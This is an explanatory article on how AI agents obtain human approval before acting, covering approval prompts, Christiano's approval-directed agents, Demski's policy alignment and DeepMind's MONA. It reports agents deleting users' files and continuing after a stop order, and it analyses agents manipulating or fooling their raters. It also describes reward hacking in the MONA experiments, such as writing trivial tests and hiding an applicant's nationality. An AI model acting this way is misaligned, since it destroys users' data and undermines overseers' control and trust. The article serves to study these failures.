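# Eliciting a human supervisor's approval of an AI agent's planned action

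## What it means to approve an action in advance

In work on AI agents, eliciting approval means finding out whether a human supervisor accepts an action before the agent carries it out. The agent can ask the supervisor, or it can predict the answer and act on that prediction. Either way, it is hard to say what counts as approval, because a person can approve of an action in one sense and object to it in another.

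Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents. A language model generates each step, and a surrounding program, called a harness, either executes it immediately or pauses to request approval. The supervisor is the human whose approval counts, often the person who set the task. A planned action is a step, or a whole plan, that the agent has chosen but not yet carried out.

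Suppose a supervisor asks an office agent to free space on a shared drive. The agent searches the drive and plans to delete 400 files that look old or duplicated. Last month the supervisor said that clean-ups like this are fine. Today a prompt asks for approval, and the supervisor clicks yes. The supervisor would have said no if they had read the list of files first. A week later a colleague needs one of the deleted folders, and the supervisor regrets clicking yes.

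Approval prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. That estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic cannot see any later review by its customers.

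### Why the question comes before the act

Someone who finds a wrong figure in a report can replace it with the right one. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose output people treat as fact, points out that an executed action can't be corrected this way because it has already happened.

Deletion is the clearest case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among those that involved real harm or a working attack, 39% concerned deletion. Of the reports detailed enough to judge recovery, 40% described permanent loss, total or partial, and another 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort. People seldom publicly report agents that handle files correctly, so these percentages describe known accidents and are weak evidence about agent work in general. Anthropic estimated that 0.8%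 of actions in its sample of ordinary traffic were irreversible. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to require advance approval, but only for a small share of what agents do.

It is not always obvious which actions belong to that remainder. Whether a deletion is final, for example, depends on backups that the supervisor may not know about. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent in February 2026 to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By Davidov's account, the agent deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photos. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that the agent's script had removed a directory that the agent had classed as empty. The photos were not in the computer's trash, and Davidov recovered them only after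 Apple's support line told him of a way to restore an earlier iCloud backup. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, left Claude to update page numbers while he went to lunch. He returned to a message that the syllabus and a year of lecture notes were gone, though Dropbox still had copies.

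A supervisor who gives feedback only after the event also has to respond as fast as the agent acts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that rate, an agent would delete the 400 files on the shared drive in less than a second.

Even a supervisor who is watching may fail to stop a deletion. Summer Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for a go-ahead before acting. The inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to fit the model's context window, and the instruction was lost. Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's account, describes a screenshot in which Yue sends four messages in three minutes, the last a plain order to stop, while the agent goes on deleting. Yue had to run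 to the computer to stop it. A model may lose or ignore an instruction like this, but an approval prompt in the harness halts every step that passes through it, whatever the model has retained.

Wang and colleagues argue that settling all permissions at the start cannot be a complete solution, because new sub-goals come up during a task and nobody can list every permission beforehand. In their example, whether the instruction "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" is safe depends on how that user's project is laid out and how the user works, and a fixed rule about forbidden operations does not capture either.

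Engineers can lengthen the interval between an agent's planning and its execution. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. If the agent "deletes" 400 files there, the originals stay on the disk for someone to check. Staging can't reverse some harms, such as an agent reading a password and sending it elsewhere, so the filesystem has to get the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

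### Four judgements on one deletion

The supervisor of the shared drive has given, or would give, four separate judgements on the same action. People ordinarily call all four "approval".

| Term | Meaning | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stated approval | What the supervisor says about an action when nothing yet depends on the answer | "Fine", said last month about clean-ups in general |
| Live decision | The supervisor's yes or no when the answer determines whether the action goes ahead | Yes, clicked today |
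| Considered approval | The judgement the supervisor would reach with enough time and information | No, after reading the list |
| Actual preference | What the supervisor wants, including how they would judge the action once they know its results | Against, once the colleague needs the folder |

A developer can log what supervisors say and click. Considered approval is harder to measure because it is what someone would have said under better conditions, but a developer can approximate it by giving the supervisor the list and half an hour to review it. Evidence of actual preference tends to arrive late and incomplete. The supervisor learns that a folder was needed only when a colleague asks for it, not when someone looks for it and gives up.

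The supervisor's stated approval matches the live decision in this case, but that proves little because the supervisor had not seen a file name on either occasion. The two could easily have differed. Someone who says in conversation that clean-ups are fine may balk at a prompt that includes the number 400, and someone who sounds cautious may click yes when busy. When such differences consistently run in one direction, researchers call the pattern hypothetical bias.

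The click differs from considered approval mostly because the supervisor skipped the reading. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how people answer questions about their values, argues that direct answers fall short because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and don't have time to think some questions through. The paper considers a demanding standard, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This is the answer a person would give without those limits, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they wanted.

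The shared drive case doesn't require anything so elaborate, because the supervisor could go through 400 file names in a few minutes. Designing a city's best transit system, one of the paper's examples, would require far more. The paper also doubts that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of processes rather than a rational core with errors added. Considered approval is therefore fairly well defined when the supervisor lacked a list they could have read, but much less so when they would have needed expertise that no single person has.

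Considered approval and actual preference both go against the deletion here, but they can differ. Suppose the folder had a forgettable name and nobody on the team knew that an auditor would ask for it in the spring. The supervisor could read every line, approve the deletion carefully, and still regret it. The supervisor could also make the opposite error by reading the list and refusing the deletion, when nobody will ever open the files again and the drive will fill up.

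Some of what a supervisor wants may never come up in conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from background standards that the person might not mention even if asked to state their goals. On the shared drive, the immediate desire is free space, and the final goal is presumably a drive that the team can go on using. Not destroying a colleague's current work is a background standard, too obvious to state. Asking the supervisor more questions will not necessarily reveal it.

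Confusing the four judgements leads to mistakes. An agent that treats last month's remark as permission for today's deletion mistakes stated approval for a live decision. A company that counts yes-clicks as proof that its agent does what customers want makes a bigger leap, from live decisions to actual preference.

### The stages of elicitation

Eliciting approval begins with choosing which actions to ask about. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help to run scientific computing jobs. At its middle setting, an agent can read files and logs and edit the user's own workflow and data directories without approval. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always triggers a prompt, since the agent might otherwise alter its own permissions. Submitting a job also triggers one, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework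 for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that too many prompts lead users to click approve by reflex, known as approval fatigue, while with too few the agent can do irreversible damage.

For each planned action, the system then decides whether to ask the supervisor or go ahead on a prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule: the agent asks a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Deleting files is on that list, so the shared-drive agent would have to ask even if it put its chance of success at 99%. An agent can also ask too often, and Askell and Carlsmith count needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid. But if the agent relies on a prediction that turns out to be wrong, the supervisor never sees the question.

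Most harnesses ask for approval by showing the command that the agent intends to run, but Zhong and colleagues observe that a command may reveal very little about its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt "Delete 400 files?" is accurate, but a supervisor who sees only the number can approve deleting a folder without knowing that it is included.

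Receiving the answer is often trivial, but on long tasks the agent may email its question and wait. The drive can change in the meantime, for example if a colleague saves new work into one of the folders. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which deals with the gap between a decision and its execution, warns that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action than the one that runs.

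The last stage is applying the answer to other actions. One prompt from OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, lets the supervisor say yes and not be asked again about a particular text-editing command, which turns a single answer into a standing rule. Wang and colleagues found that such permissions tend only to grow, and that just two of the systems they examined offered any way to narrow them. Approving one clean-up can therefore permit others that the supervisor would have refused.

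### Reward, reinforcement learning and reward models

Developers can also generalise from people's answers by using them to train the agent with a reward, a number that is higher when the agent behaves better. The reward can come from a game's score, a program that checks whether code works, or a person's rating.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on that number. The agent tries something, and the training procedure computes the reward and adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, but the result depends on whether the reward favours the behaviour the developer intended.

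People are too slow and too expensive to rate every attempt, so developers collect human judgements on a sample and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score a behaviour. They then optimise the AI system using those predictions as the reward. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes this method and reports that by 2019 it had worked in simple cases such as Atari games and basic robotics. The paper adds that the questions put to people have to change as the system learns new kinds of action, because the reward model is accurate only where it has relevant answers to generalise from. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its supervisor to rate highest, so it needs a similar prediction when it chooses.

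For the shared drive, a developer might have supervisors rate several hundred proposed clean-ups and train a reward model on the ratings. The model would then score plans that no supervisor had seen. The meaning of its scores would depend on how the supervisors rated the clean-ups. If they checked only the number of files, a high score would predict quick approval, and a plan to remove a needed folder could score high. To get scores that predict considered approval, the developer would have to pay people to read the lists of files.

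## Choosing the action the supervisor would rate highest

An agent that can predict its supervisor's ratings can use them to choose each action as well as for training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he specifies that the agent should predict the rating the supervisor would give each available action after considering it at length.

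The agent predicts how highly the supervisor would rate an action after careful thought, so the supervisor doesn't have to be present or actually rate anything.

### The rule

Write *R*(*a*) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that the supervisor would give action *a* after long thought. The agent doesn't know *R*(*a*), so it averages over the possible ratings and weights each by its probability. That average is the expected rating, E[*R*(*a*)], and the rule is:

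> take the action *a* with the largest E[*R*(*a*)]

A goal-directed agent works from outcomes. It has a function *U* that gives each outcome *o* a value, and it forecasts how likely each outcome is after each action:

> take the action *a* with the largest Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

If the agent on the shared drive is goal-directed, someone has to supply its utility function, *U*. If *U* counts free gigabytes, wiping the drive scores highest. A penalty for lost work would help, but the developer would also have to think of everything else that matters, such as colleagues' access rights and the state of the backups. An approval-directed agent instead predicts how the supervisor would rate "wipe the drive", and few supervisors would rate it highly. The difficulty of describing what people want remains, but it is now part of predicting the supervisor's rating.

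To turn the rule into a program, we have to define the rating. Christiano's simplest version uses a system that can assign probabilities to sentences. For each available action, the agent asks this system how good the supervisor would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano assumed such a system for convenience, but present-day language models come close to it.

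The limit is a few hours because someone who thought about a question for years might end up with different priorities or strange beliefs. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions resemble ordinary life and are easier to predict.

In *learn policies or goals*, Christiano notes that an approval-directed agent can also infer what people are trying to achieve whenever that helps it find highly rated actions.

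### The weaker of agent and supervisor

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it expects the supervisor to approve, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decision can be. For example, an approval-directed chess program that picks the moves a weak player would rate highest passes over a winning sacrifice that the player would mistake for a blunder, while a goal-directed program looks for the move that wins.

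Christiano gives several reasons for wanting such an agent anyway. One person can supervise many agents at once, because the ratings are hypothetical and take none of that person's time. The imagined supervisor can spend hours on a decision that a real one would consider for ten seconds, and can have assistants, powerful computers or even hindsight. An early agent can also help its supervisor judge better, or supervise a more capable successor.

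The ratings can also apply to very small steps. A chess program might use predicted ratings to decide which line of play to examine next, and a mediocre player may judge that choice quite sensibly. If the program makes billions of such choices, each as good as a thoughtful person's, Christiano expects the program as a whole to be much smarter than the supervisor.

The agent gets these benefits only through its predictions. A supervisor with hindsight would rate deleting the auditor's folder close to 0. But if nothing in the agent's data suggests that an auditor will ask for the folder, the agent has no reason to expect that low rating, and it deletes the folder.

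### What happens when the specification is wrong

Christiano's central claim for the method is that small mistakes in setting it up should do limited damage. Suppose an apathetic supervisor would judge every plan superficially. The resulting agent does careless work, and people notice. It has no reason to hide the carelessness unless the supervisor's ratings happen to favour hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal does have a reason to hide the error, because a developer who found it would change the goal, and the agent would then achieve less of its current goal.

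"Limited" here means that the agent doesn't resist correction. The immediate loss can still be severe. For example, an agent could delete 15 years of family photos because it mispredicted its supervisor's rating and still have failed gracefully in Christiano's sense.

Christiano also argues that the method avoids locking in early decisions. A developer who gives an agent a fixed goal has to decide in advance what that goal implies in situations nobody has foreseen. The developer may also unintentionally fix how the agent handles probabilities or very large stakes. An approval-directed agent instead predicts what the supervisor would approve of in each new situation. It repairs a flaw in its own design if the supervisor would approve of the repair.

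The supervisor can improve too. Christiano proposes starting with simple agents and ordinary supervisors and strengthening both together, since rating a clean-up takes far less ability than rating the entire future of the universe. This works only if the early supervisors approve of better ones and can recognise a real improvement. The agent's stability depends on its supervisor's, because the agent will hand control to a charlatan if its supervisor would approve of that.

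In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano classes approval-directed agents as a type of act-based agent. Other types include imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All act-based agents work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, and none pursues a distant goal of its own.

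Christiano compares the acceptable interpretations of human preferences to a huge crater around the correct one. An agent that starts with any acceptable interpretation will do things such as consult the user and avoid manipulating them, which over time leads it towards the correct interpretation. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them.

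According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks this is too optimistic because a model that predicts human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility. It would then use its own version of utility, which differs from theirs, and could recommend something irreversible and terrible because that action scores highest. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that the real issue is how hard it is for a model to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least doubtful.

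Current language models easily predict that people object to being killed, which supports Christiano's view on blatant cases. This provides little evidence about actions whose harm is hard to see from a description, such as the dangerous item in a list of 400 files.

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so they behave wisely only if their users are wise. Christiano thinks users can lag somewhat behind the agent, since a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in seconds, and could use other AI systems to help. But if people can't understand how an action serves their goals, the agent doesn't take it.

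### Rating an uncertain action

The agent's behaviour depends on how the supervisor rates actions, and one natural rating method can make the agent reckless. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the supervisor knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

Suppose the supervisor always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing is best. If it is about to collapse, a detour is best. The agent doesn't know which is true, so it averages:

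| Action and rating scheme | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, with the best action rated 1 and others 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Detour, with the best action rated 1 and others 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Detour, with a small penalty for needless caution | 0.995 | 1 | about 0.995 |

Under the all-or-nothing scheme, the agent crosses, and it would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%. It chooses the action most likely to be best, and the scheme treats a wasted half hour and a fatal fall as equally bad.

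One of Christiano's remedies is to rate the decision by what the agent knew. The supervisor gives crossing a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe, and a low rating otherwise, even if the bridge holds. An agent that is only 99% sure the bridge is safe therefore expects a low rating for crossing.

The other remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the results are. Crossing a bridge that collapses gets a very bad rating, while an unnecessary detour lowers the rating only a little. The bottom row of the table uses 0.995 for the detour when the bridge holds. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, which beats the 0.99 for crossing.

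With a 1% risk, the agent takes the detour only if the penalty for needless caution is below about 0.0101. A supervisor who takes off 0.02 for every wasted detour, which sounds lenient, gets an agent that drives across. The penalty has to match how bad a wasted detour really is compared with a death, and people don't naturally think in hundredths of a point when a death is involved.

Christiano suggests that the supervisor should probably use both remedies, and adds that this is easier if the supervisor understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. Similarly, in the shared drive example, the agent will delete a folder if it is 99% sure nobody needs it and expects an all-or-nothing rating from a supervisor who knows whether anyone does.

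The supervisor can also rate asking as the best action. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings the supervisor sometimes make the agent consult the real person even when it already predicts the answer correctly. An agent with that habit will also ask when it is wrongly confident.

### Ratings that arrive afterwards

Christiano's more demanding version assumes no shared language. The agent has only an algorithm that learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. This version most closely resembles systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network. Christiano later came to think that such systems could be approval-directed.

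The agent keeps a probabilistic model of what it will observe and what approval value each action will have at each moment. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected approval value for that moment, then records its sensor readings. At any time the supervisor may rate any action at any past moment, including actions the agent considered but did not take. The agent then updates its model.

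A sufficiently clever agent of this kind will work out that "approval" means whatever the supervisor eventually types in, so it might try to influence what the supervisor types. Christiano says it will make no effort to do so, unlike AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises its future reward. AIXI would take control of the reward signal if it could. Critics answered that an agent seeking the highest rating would do much the same if a single action could take over the input terminal or change the supervisor's mind.

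The disagreement turns on which ratings the agent compares. Suppose it can send the supervisor a plain report or a manipulative one, and that the manipulative report really would change how the supervisor rates things. There are four possible ratings, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Action | Rating by the supervisor as they are now | Rating by the manipulated supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.8 | 0.2 |
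| Manipulative report | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A reward maximiser would receive 0.8 for the plain report, which leaves the supervisor as they are, and 1.0 for the manipulative report, which changes the supervisor. It therefore gives the manipulative report.

Christiano's agent compares how the same supervisor would rate the two actions, whether or not that supervisor has been manipulated. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that it will manipulate the supervisor. The plain report then has an expected rating of 0.8 − 0.6*p*, and the manipulative one 0.1 + 0.9*p*. If the agent thinks manipulation is unlikely, say *p* = 0.05, it chooses the plain report, which has an expected rating of 0.77 compared with about 0.15 for the manipulative one. Flattery that adds 0.2 to every rating doesn't change the choice, because it raises the ratings of both actions equally.

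But the two lines cross at a *p* of about 0.47. If an agent expects to manipulate its supervisor with a higher probability than that, it will find manipulation the better-rated choice and so do what it expected to do. Christiano's claim is therefore too strong as stated. The agent lacks the reward maximiser's standing incentive to manipulate, but the rule still allows manipulation in this self-fulfilling case.

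A developer can exclude it by asking for the rating the supervisor would give if the agent did not carry out the action. This sets *p* to zero, so the manipulative report scores 0.1. The developer can also keep each action too small to contain a whole takeover.

Another risk is that someone other than the supervisor gets access to the terminal and enters ratings. An agent that expects this may start choosing actions the outsider would rate highly before the outsider has entered any ratings. In the worst case Christiano describes, this change in the agent's behaviour itself gives the outsider access.

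### Searching for actions that fool the rater

An agent can exploit its supervisor's mistakes without manipulating the supervisor. People rate some bad actions highly because they misunderstand them, and an agent that looks for the highest rating will tend to find those actions. In a comment on Christiano's essay about act-based agents, Ryan Carey accepts that actions close to good human behaviour may well be good, but has doubts about optimising. An agent that samples from ordinary human actions stays close to familiar behaviour, while one that searches for the highest rating may choose an extreme action that nobody foresaw.

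The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the supervisor would rate highly, even if the supervisor's judgement stays the same. Suppose that one clean-up plan in a thousand is harmful but would get a perfect rating because its description hides the harm. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that considers ten thousand is almost certain to find one and rank it at the top because of its perfect rating.

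In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Issa Rice collects the doubts about this family of designs and finds two main kinds. The first is that approval-directed agents may be goal-directed after all, with approval as the goal, and so have the same motive to trick people as other goal-directed agents. The second is that if the best way to predict a supervisor involves building a component that plans and pursues goals, that component might eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around it.

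Christiano's answer to both is to apply the rule inside the agent as well, to its decisions about which calculations to run and which options to examine. If the agent chose a calculation because it expected the result to help it find highly rated actions, its internal behaviour would be goal-directed. Instead, it runs the calculation because the supervisor would rate running it highly. A supervisor would not approve of the step "look for plans whose descriptions mislead me", so the agent doesn't take that step and has no search aimed at the supervisor's errors. In Christiano's phrase, such actions "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

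An agent can't choose every step of its computation by predicting the supervisor's rating, since the prediction itself requires steps. Christiano accepts that the lowest levels are ordinary code and simple heuristics, which run because a programmer put them there or because training favoured them. A goal-directed agent also depends on this kind of code.

Under this reply, the agent has no motive to trick the supervisor deliberately, but the supervisor can still make mistakes, and can misjudge an internal step as easily as a deletion. "Consider more options" sounds harmless, yet it turned a 1% chance into near certainty in the example above. Someone also has to build an agent whose internal steps follow predicted approval. Christiano said that whether this can be done without introducing goals internally is probably the most important open question about the proposal.

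Rice also replies that the designers intend the supervisor to be much smarter than the agent during training, which makes tricks easier to spot. Rice adds that the agent searches over single actions rather than long sequences, so every step of a scheme to deceive the supervisor would need to earn high approval. This protection depends on what counts as one action, as Rice notes. An action like "tidy the drive" can include almost anything, so it is harder to inspect than "delete this file".

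### Whose beliefs should decide

A supervisor's rating depends on both what the supervisor wants and what they believe will happen. An agent might know more than the supervisor, so a designer could have it adopt the supervisor's values but rely on its own beliefs. Abram Demski argues against separating values from beliefs in this way in *Policy Alignment* (2018).

Write H(*o* | *a*) for the probability that the human gives to outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and A(*o* | *a*) for the agent's own probability. *U* is the human's utility function, and Demski assumes for the sake of argument that the agent knows it exactly. The usual approach, value learning, and Demski's alternative then differ in a single term:

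> value learning: take the action with the largest Σ A(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)
>
> policy alignment: take the action with the largest Σ H(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

Demski first called the alternative "policy approval" and later dropped the name because it suggested Christiano's agents. The ideas are related, but Christiano's agent predicts a rating, whereas Demski's calculates with the person's probabilities and values. Demski's agent can therefore find plans that the person would endorse but lacks the computing power to discover.

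The clearest case for policy alignment is one where the agent and the humans disagree about whether a plan will work. Demski describes this case in words; the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the humans if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. The agent puts the chance of success at 95%, so it expects a gain of 4.5. The humans put it at 20%, so they expect a loss of 78. There is no time to test who is right. Unlike a policy-aligned agent, a value learner carries out the plan against the wishes of everyone it serves.

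Demski concedes that this should rarely happen, because a value learner that understood people would know they want a say in large decisions and might arrange safeguards early. Even with policy alignment, the agent has to rely on its own beliefs to estimate what the humans believe and want. If it estimates badly, it can carry out the plan by mistake.

Demski also gives a more theoretical reason, which is that we can't fully separate a person's beliefs from their values by looking at their choices. A person who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely or may care very little about what happens if it comes true, and both explanations can fit every choice the person ever makes. An agent that tries to keep the values and discard the beliefs may therefore have no fact on which to base the separation. Policy alignment avoids this problem because it needs only the combination of the two.

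Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion below Demski's post. Suppose an AI system knows the winning lottery numbers and has no chance to explain how. Shah argued that it should buy the ticket, even though its owner, who doesn't know this, would prefer that it didn't. If the system has the right values and better information, acting on them serves the owner well. Shah accepted that developers may have practical reasons to build systems that do what people prefer, since errors in learning someone's values could be catastrophic. But that concern is about getting the values wrong, and it gives no reason to prefer human beliefs to better ones.

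Demski answered that the owner's beliefs include beliefs about the AI system. If the owner thinks the system is reliable about lottery numbers, they will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the system is confident, so a policy-aligned agent buys one. But an owner with good reason to think the system is unreliable has no reason to want the purchase. A system that bought the ticket no matter how deluded people thought it was would be hard to correct, and building it would make no sense to them.

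The two positions on the lottery ticket are closer than they seem. If the owner thinks a two-dollar ticket has even a one in 100,000 chance of winning a million dollars, its expected return is ten dollars, so the owner would welcome the purchase with very little trust in the system. The owner would need a great deal of trust to welcome a plan that risks large losses, so Demski's rule holds the agent back mainly where a wrong belief would do a lot of harm.

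Shah also objected that if the agent can't use its own better forecasts, it is unclear how it would outperform people. If it first explains its plan and so changes what they believe, it is aligning itself to something it can manipulate. Demski gave a partial answer, which is that the agent may use a planning program or forecasting method that people trust more than they trust themselves, because they would want it to. The supervisor still has to know which methods deserve that trust, and Demski admitted that people may easily be wrong about this.

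### Byrnes's reassessment

Christiano had hoped to build approval-directed agents by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In each round of IDA, a person works with AI assistants to make better decisions than the person could alone, and developers train a new model to imitate the result. The new model then becomes the assistant in the next round. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any version of IDA would work very well, but thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent may be worth keeping without IDA.

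Byrnes takes the case for the idea from Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), which compares two ways for an agent to cheat. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function has a reason to edit the function, which is a form of wireheading (tampering with the source of its own reward). A designer can prevent this by having the agent judge each plan with its current function, which would give a low score to a plan to edit it. An agent that maximises a human's evaluation has a similar reason to deceive or brainwash the human. The matching remedy is to have the human as they are now judge the plan, since few people would approve of being brainwashed.

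That remedy is impractical with human supervisors alone, because an agent would need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than any staff could provide, and would describe many of its plans in terms that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the supervisor, and the substitute's ratings will sometimes differ from the supervisor's.

The other problem is that the substitute is only as competent as the supervisor. It judges the agent's ideas as they form, so the supervisor's ignorance hinders the agent at every step. Byrnes imagines an agent that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers an approach whose name means nothing to its supervisor. A faithful copy of that supervisor can't judge whether the approach is worth trying. As in Christiano's account, the weaker of agent and supervisor sets the limit, and Byrnes rejects the solutions that IDA offered.

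Byrnes adds an example from human psychology, in which a man called Alex admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love to have the friend's approval and could perhaps get it by faking honesty. But as soon as he thinks of this plan, he imagines the friend being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad now even though it would please the real friend later. Byrnes concludes that a capable mind can use present, imagined approval to reject plans for winning future approval dishonestly.

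The example shows that such a mechanism can exist alongside general intelligence, but not how to build one or keep the imagined judge accurate. A commenter on the post asked what would correct imagined approval once it drifted away from what is actually good, and Byrnes had no method to offer. He says in the post that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

In a longer follow-up, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes is more sceptical of making an AI system want a particular person's approval, the most direct way to copy Alex. Developers can choose whose approval the system seeks, but they have little control over how it learns to get that approval. The person expressed approval on every occasion they approved, though the system may not have been honest each time. Byrnes also expects a system to learn to seem honest before it learns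 to be honest, because how it comes across directly affects how the person will react next.

Byrnes therefore leans towards starting from a different drive, an innate dislike of confusion and enjoyment of understanding. A system with this drive might come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then to take pride in resembling them. Byrnes would still have the system want real people's approval, partly because this encourages respect for what others want, although it also encourages flattery. Byrnes leaves open how to balance these motives.

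## Training an agent on approval given in advance

A developer can collect a supervisor's forecasts during training and use them as the reward, instead of having the agent predict the supervisor's rating whenever it acts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted because it adjusts each action using only that action's own reward, but the supervisor looks further ahead and gives a higher reward to actions that seem useful for what comes later.

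MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Developers usually change the reward when they notice a hack, but that fails when nobody notices. MONA targets hacks that need at least two steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to collect extra reward later, and it doesn't require the supervisor to recognise the hack.

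### What each method rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. Write *r*ₜ for the reward at step *t*, and *γ* (gamma) for a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training pushes the agent towards the action with the largest value of

> *r*ₜ + E[*γ* · *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*² · *r*ₜ₊₂ + …]

where E means the expected value and the sum runs to the end of the task. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds a forecast, so it pushes the agent towards the action with the largest value of

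> *I*ₜ + *A*ₜ

Here *I*ₜ is the action's immediate reward, and *A*ₜ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The supervisor makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive works in two steps. It first writes a checklist for judging the clean-up. It then does the clean-up, and a program scores the result against the checklist. A thorough checklist asks whether each file has a backup and whether anyone has opened it this year. A lax one asks only whether there is more free space. The supervisor rates the checklist before the clean-up begins, and the numbers here are illustrative, with *γ* set to 1:

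| Checklist | Supervisor's rating, step 1 | Clean-up score, step 2 | Credit for the checklist, ordinary training | Credit for the checklist, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Lax | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the lax checklist because it makes the second step easy. MONA still trains the agent to score well in the second step, but that score doesn't affect how the agent learns to write checklists. With MONA, the agent learns to write the thorough checklist because the supervisor likes it a little more, even if the supervisor doesn't see that the lax one is a trick.

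If the supervisor rated both checklists 0.8, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and the agent would probably keep whatever habit it started with. Filan raised this problem in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that a trick's first step usually looks odd to a person, so it should get a slightly lower rating than a sensible step. MONA therefore needs a supervisor who at least mildly prefers honest first steps.

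Farquhar and colleagues also define a control incentive, which an agent has over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. They prove that ordinary training gives the agent this incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the current state, the immediate reward and the supervisor's approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

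### The three experiments

The researchers built three small environments in which ordinary training tends to produce a multi-step hack. In each, they gave both methods the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

| Environment | Task | Undesired strategy | Source of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes only those | A language model that rates whether each test is valid and correct |
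| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone | Hide the nationality in the summary | A language model that penalises any hint of nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then score twice | The future reward expected from a program that does the task as intended |

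In the programming environment, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. An agent can cheat on a counting problem by testing only the empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then writing code that always returns zero. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

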